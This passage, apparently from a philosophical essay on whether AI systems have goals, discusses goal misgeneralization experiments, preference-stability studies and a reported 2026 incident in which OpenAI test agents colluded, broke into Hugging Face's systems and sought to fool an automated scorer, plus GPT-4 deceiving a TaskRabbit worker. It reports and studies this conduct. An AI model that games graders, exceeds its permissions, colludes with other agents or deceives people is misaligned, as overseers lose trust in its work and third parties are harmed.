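Observing more of the same kind of behaviour wouldn't help, since the pairs all predict the same behaviour. Preferring simple explanations wouldn't help either. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some of the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. A realistic account of a person's values and the many ways she fails to act on them would probably be more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that can't be inferred from the behaviour.

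The weakest useful assumption is that agents tend to choose what they consider better. Some philosophers make this part of the definition of desire. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By this definition, a robot that has true beliefs about where the charger is and reliably heads for it can't want to avoid it. The reversed pair is then just an unusual way of writing down an ordinary desire. But people also act against their desires, as when a smoker who wants to quit lights another cigarette. The definition allows for such failures because it requires only a tendency, but behaviour doesn't determine how many failures are too many for the desire to count as present.

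Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is about behaviour, but researchers can also examine a model's internals. Doing so is most useful for testing the pair with a zero reward, which describes a fixed habit. If changing an internal state that tracks the charger's position makes the robot go somewhere else, the robot isn't just repeating a fixed sequence of movements. Examining internals helps less with the reversed pair, because a researcher can label the same internal number as a value that the system raises or a penalty that it lowers.

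### Coins, cheese and ambulances

The simplest way to test for a goal is to move the object that an agent seems to want. The best-known example tested a small game-playing network, not a language model. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was at the far right-hand end of all 100,000 training levels. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

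Pursuing *get the coin* or *get to the end* would have earned the same reward on every training level. The test counts strongly against *get the coin*, but *get to the end*, *reach the far wall* and *keep moving right* all remain possible descriptions of the goal. The ambiguity was easy to reduce in training. Putting the coin elsewhere in only about 2 per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

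A similar experiment suggests that looking for a single goal may be a mistake. Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that moved a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. The researchers found 11 parts of the network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly control where the mouse went by altering them. This is evidence that the network had a state that represented the cheese and directed the mouse towards it, although the network also tended to head for the corner.

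Researchers can change a chatbot's situation by changing what they tell it. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a test by Francis Ward and colleagues. Roughly, a system intended an outcome if it behaves differently when that outcome is already certain. Suppose a user tells GPT-4 that he is having a heart attack, and it tells him to call an ambulance. If its advice changes when he says that one is on its way, then by this test GPT-4 intended him to call. The test also excludes side effects. GPT-4's answer makes the user read several sentences, but it presumably wouldn't change its advice if it learned that he was going to read several sentences anyway.

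Several descriptions of the goal still fit the result of a single version of the test. The reply "An ambulance is on its way" means both that someone has called and that help is coming. To separate these two possibilities, a tester could reply instead that a doctor is already treating him, or that he has called but no ambulance is free. A model could also pass out of trained habit, since it may have learned a stock answer to each of these replies from thousands of first-aid conversations.

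Smith and colleagues consider a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. They think it is probably more like an opossum that plays dead by instinct than a poker player who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. If the model were trying to mislead Alice, its answers would probably depend on what she already believed. The more situations a model adapts to in ways that would serve such a goal, the less plausible it is that the model has a separate habit for each.

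### Whether a model's preferences are stable

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. A slight change to the prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. They suggest two replies but don't fully endorse either.

One reply is that each conversation is a separate agent. The poems a chatbot wrote yesterday have no bearing on its chess game with a user today, but its moves in that game may still be best explained by a goal of winning. The other reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. The model would then say different things to different people because it was telling them what they wanted to hear. This second reply needs limits, because with suitable assumptions about what a model believes,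 almost any answer can count as an attempt to please. Outright refusals, which chatbots do give, are harder to explain this way.

Goldstein and Levinstein draw some of their evidence that models can act on plans from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-3 offered more as the proposer if it had first played the responder, while GPT-4's offers didn't change. GPT-4 did accept a smaller share if it had first been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can use game theory. It could also be another case of sensitivity to earlier text, so they call for tests of whether such strategies stay the same under different prompts.

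Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for stability on a larger scale in *Utility Engineering*. They drew up 500 possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer. Choices can be circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular. The largest models' choices were circular in less than 1 per cent of sets. A single scale of values fitted the larger models' choices well, but some of the implied values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

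The experiment is good evidence that the answers had a pattern, but the pattern doesn't establish that a model has a goal. A program that always prefers the outcome that comes first in the alphabet would also never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model could also answer by predicting which outcome people, or some character, would say they preferred. Some of the regularity depends on how the researchers interpreted the answers. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent between the outcomes. But it might pick the first option out of habit, not because it is indifferent.

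Mazeika and colleagues report that the preferences largely survived changes in wording and language. Later studies had less consistent results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' apparent preferences varied greatly with the format of the question. When they repeated the comparison of lives and let GPT-4o answer that the options were equal, it mostly did so. Forcing a choice may therefore have made slight leanings look like firm values.

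Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared models' stated preferences with their behavior, such as which topics they chose while moving around a virtual environment. The two often agreed, more closely for some models than for others. But the models answered equivalent versions of a well-being questionnaire inconsistently. A preference that appears in both a model's answers and its choices is a better candidate for a goal than one that appears only in its answers. This evidence suggests that some models have such preferences about some things, but it doesn't show that one scale of values governs everything a model does.

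### A real case with two descriptions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to find out why. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did, including the agents' private written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

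Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a specific weakness in a program. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One explanation is that they wanted solutions to their tasks. Another is that they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

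METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. One agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
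| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have shown both of the most common motives, so we can't use this count to choose between them. When METR's classifier assigned each agent one main motive, it assigned the scorer to about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' attempts to about 30 per cent. METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart and that its staff didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. The analysis agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

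The agents' existing knowledge is stronger evidence for the scorer explanation. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags, so they no longer needed anyone else's answers. Many were also confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. An agent with these beliefs that wanted a passing score would gain much more from learning how the scorer worked than from another copy of the answer.

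The agents' belief about the scorer was false. METR understands that OpenAI's version didn't check the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. This suggests a version of Ward's test in which researchers tell the agents the truth about the scorer. An agent that wanted only a passing score should then submit its flag and stop, whereas one that wanted a genuine solution should carry on. METR couldn't try this on the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

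The two descriptions may also conflict less than they seem to. The record of another agent's attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer, and an agent could want to see it without having decided which it was looking for. METR found that many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help and hoped only to find something interesting. Such an agent may have had the determinate goal of getting a passing score, even though nothing determines whether it was searching for a solution or for information about the scorer.

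Some agents also seem to have cared about something besides their own scores. They ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the others information. One had plenty of its budget left when others urged it to end its run for the group's benefit. It agreed, reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero." This is weak evidence of generosity, since the agent thought its task might already be spoiled. Another planned a risky experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting, having judged that the danger to its own task outweighed the likely benefit. Agents that shared discoveries when they had nothing to gain are better evidence of a goal of helping others. Nearly all of these agents ran on the same model, yet it's hard to find one ranking of goals that fits them all.

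### Borrowed goals

A sceptic could accept all these explanations and still say that an agent's goals are only those of its users. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* gives this view some support in its description of a test of GPT-4. The model asked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it shouldn't reveal that it was, and then misled the worker. The goal that people had given GPT-4 wholly determined its apparent intention to deceive. Still, GPT-4 had formed an intermediate goal that nobody had stated.

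An agent can get a goal from someone else and still have it as its own. An accountant may aim to finish the accounts by Friday only because her employer asked her to, but the aim is also hers, and it explains why she works late. A prompt may also come from a random text generator, as in Lederman and Mahowald's example, so that there is no user whose goal the model could borrow. If such a prompt happened to read "Win this game of chess", the model would presumably play just as hard, even though nobody wanted it to win.

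The more serious version of the claim, which is about content, is that whatever an agent aims at is something its user wanted. The Hugging Face case counts against this. The agents were instructed to use only the intended weakness, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was a permitted part of its task. Some described it in their reasoning as something the user had not authorised. The user wanted a flag that showed the agent could exploit the weakness, and many agents were working to make a flag look as if it showed that. This weakens the defence that the agents adopted the user's goal of capturing the flag and merely chose forbidden means, like an employee who falsifies a report to meet a target.

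Helping other agents is even harder to trace to the user, whose instructions didn't ask for it. It might come from the developer's training instead, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent may also have taken requests from the others as instructions. But OpenAI didn't want these agents to collaborate, so the goal wasn't a copy of the company's either. The agents might have had no such goal and only learned to answer requests from other agents. One could test this by telling an agent that the others had already passed and seeing whether it kept sending them advice.
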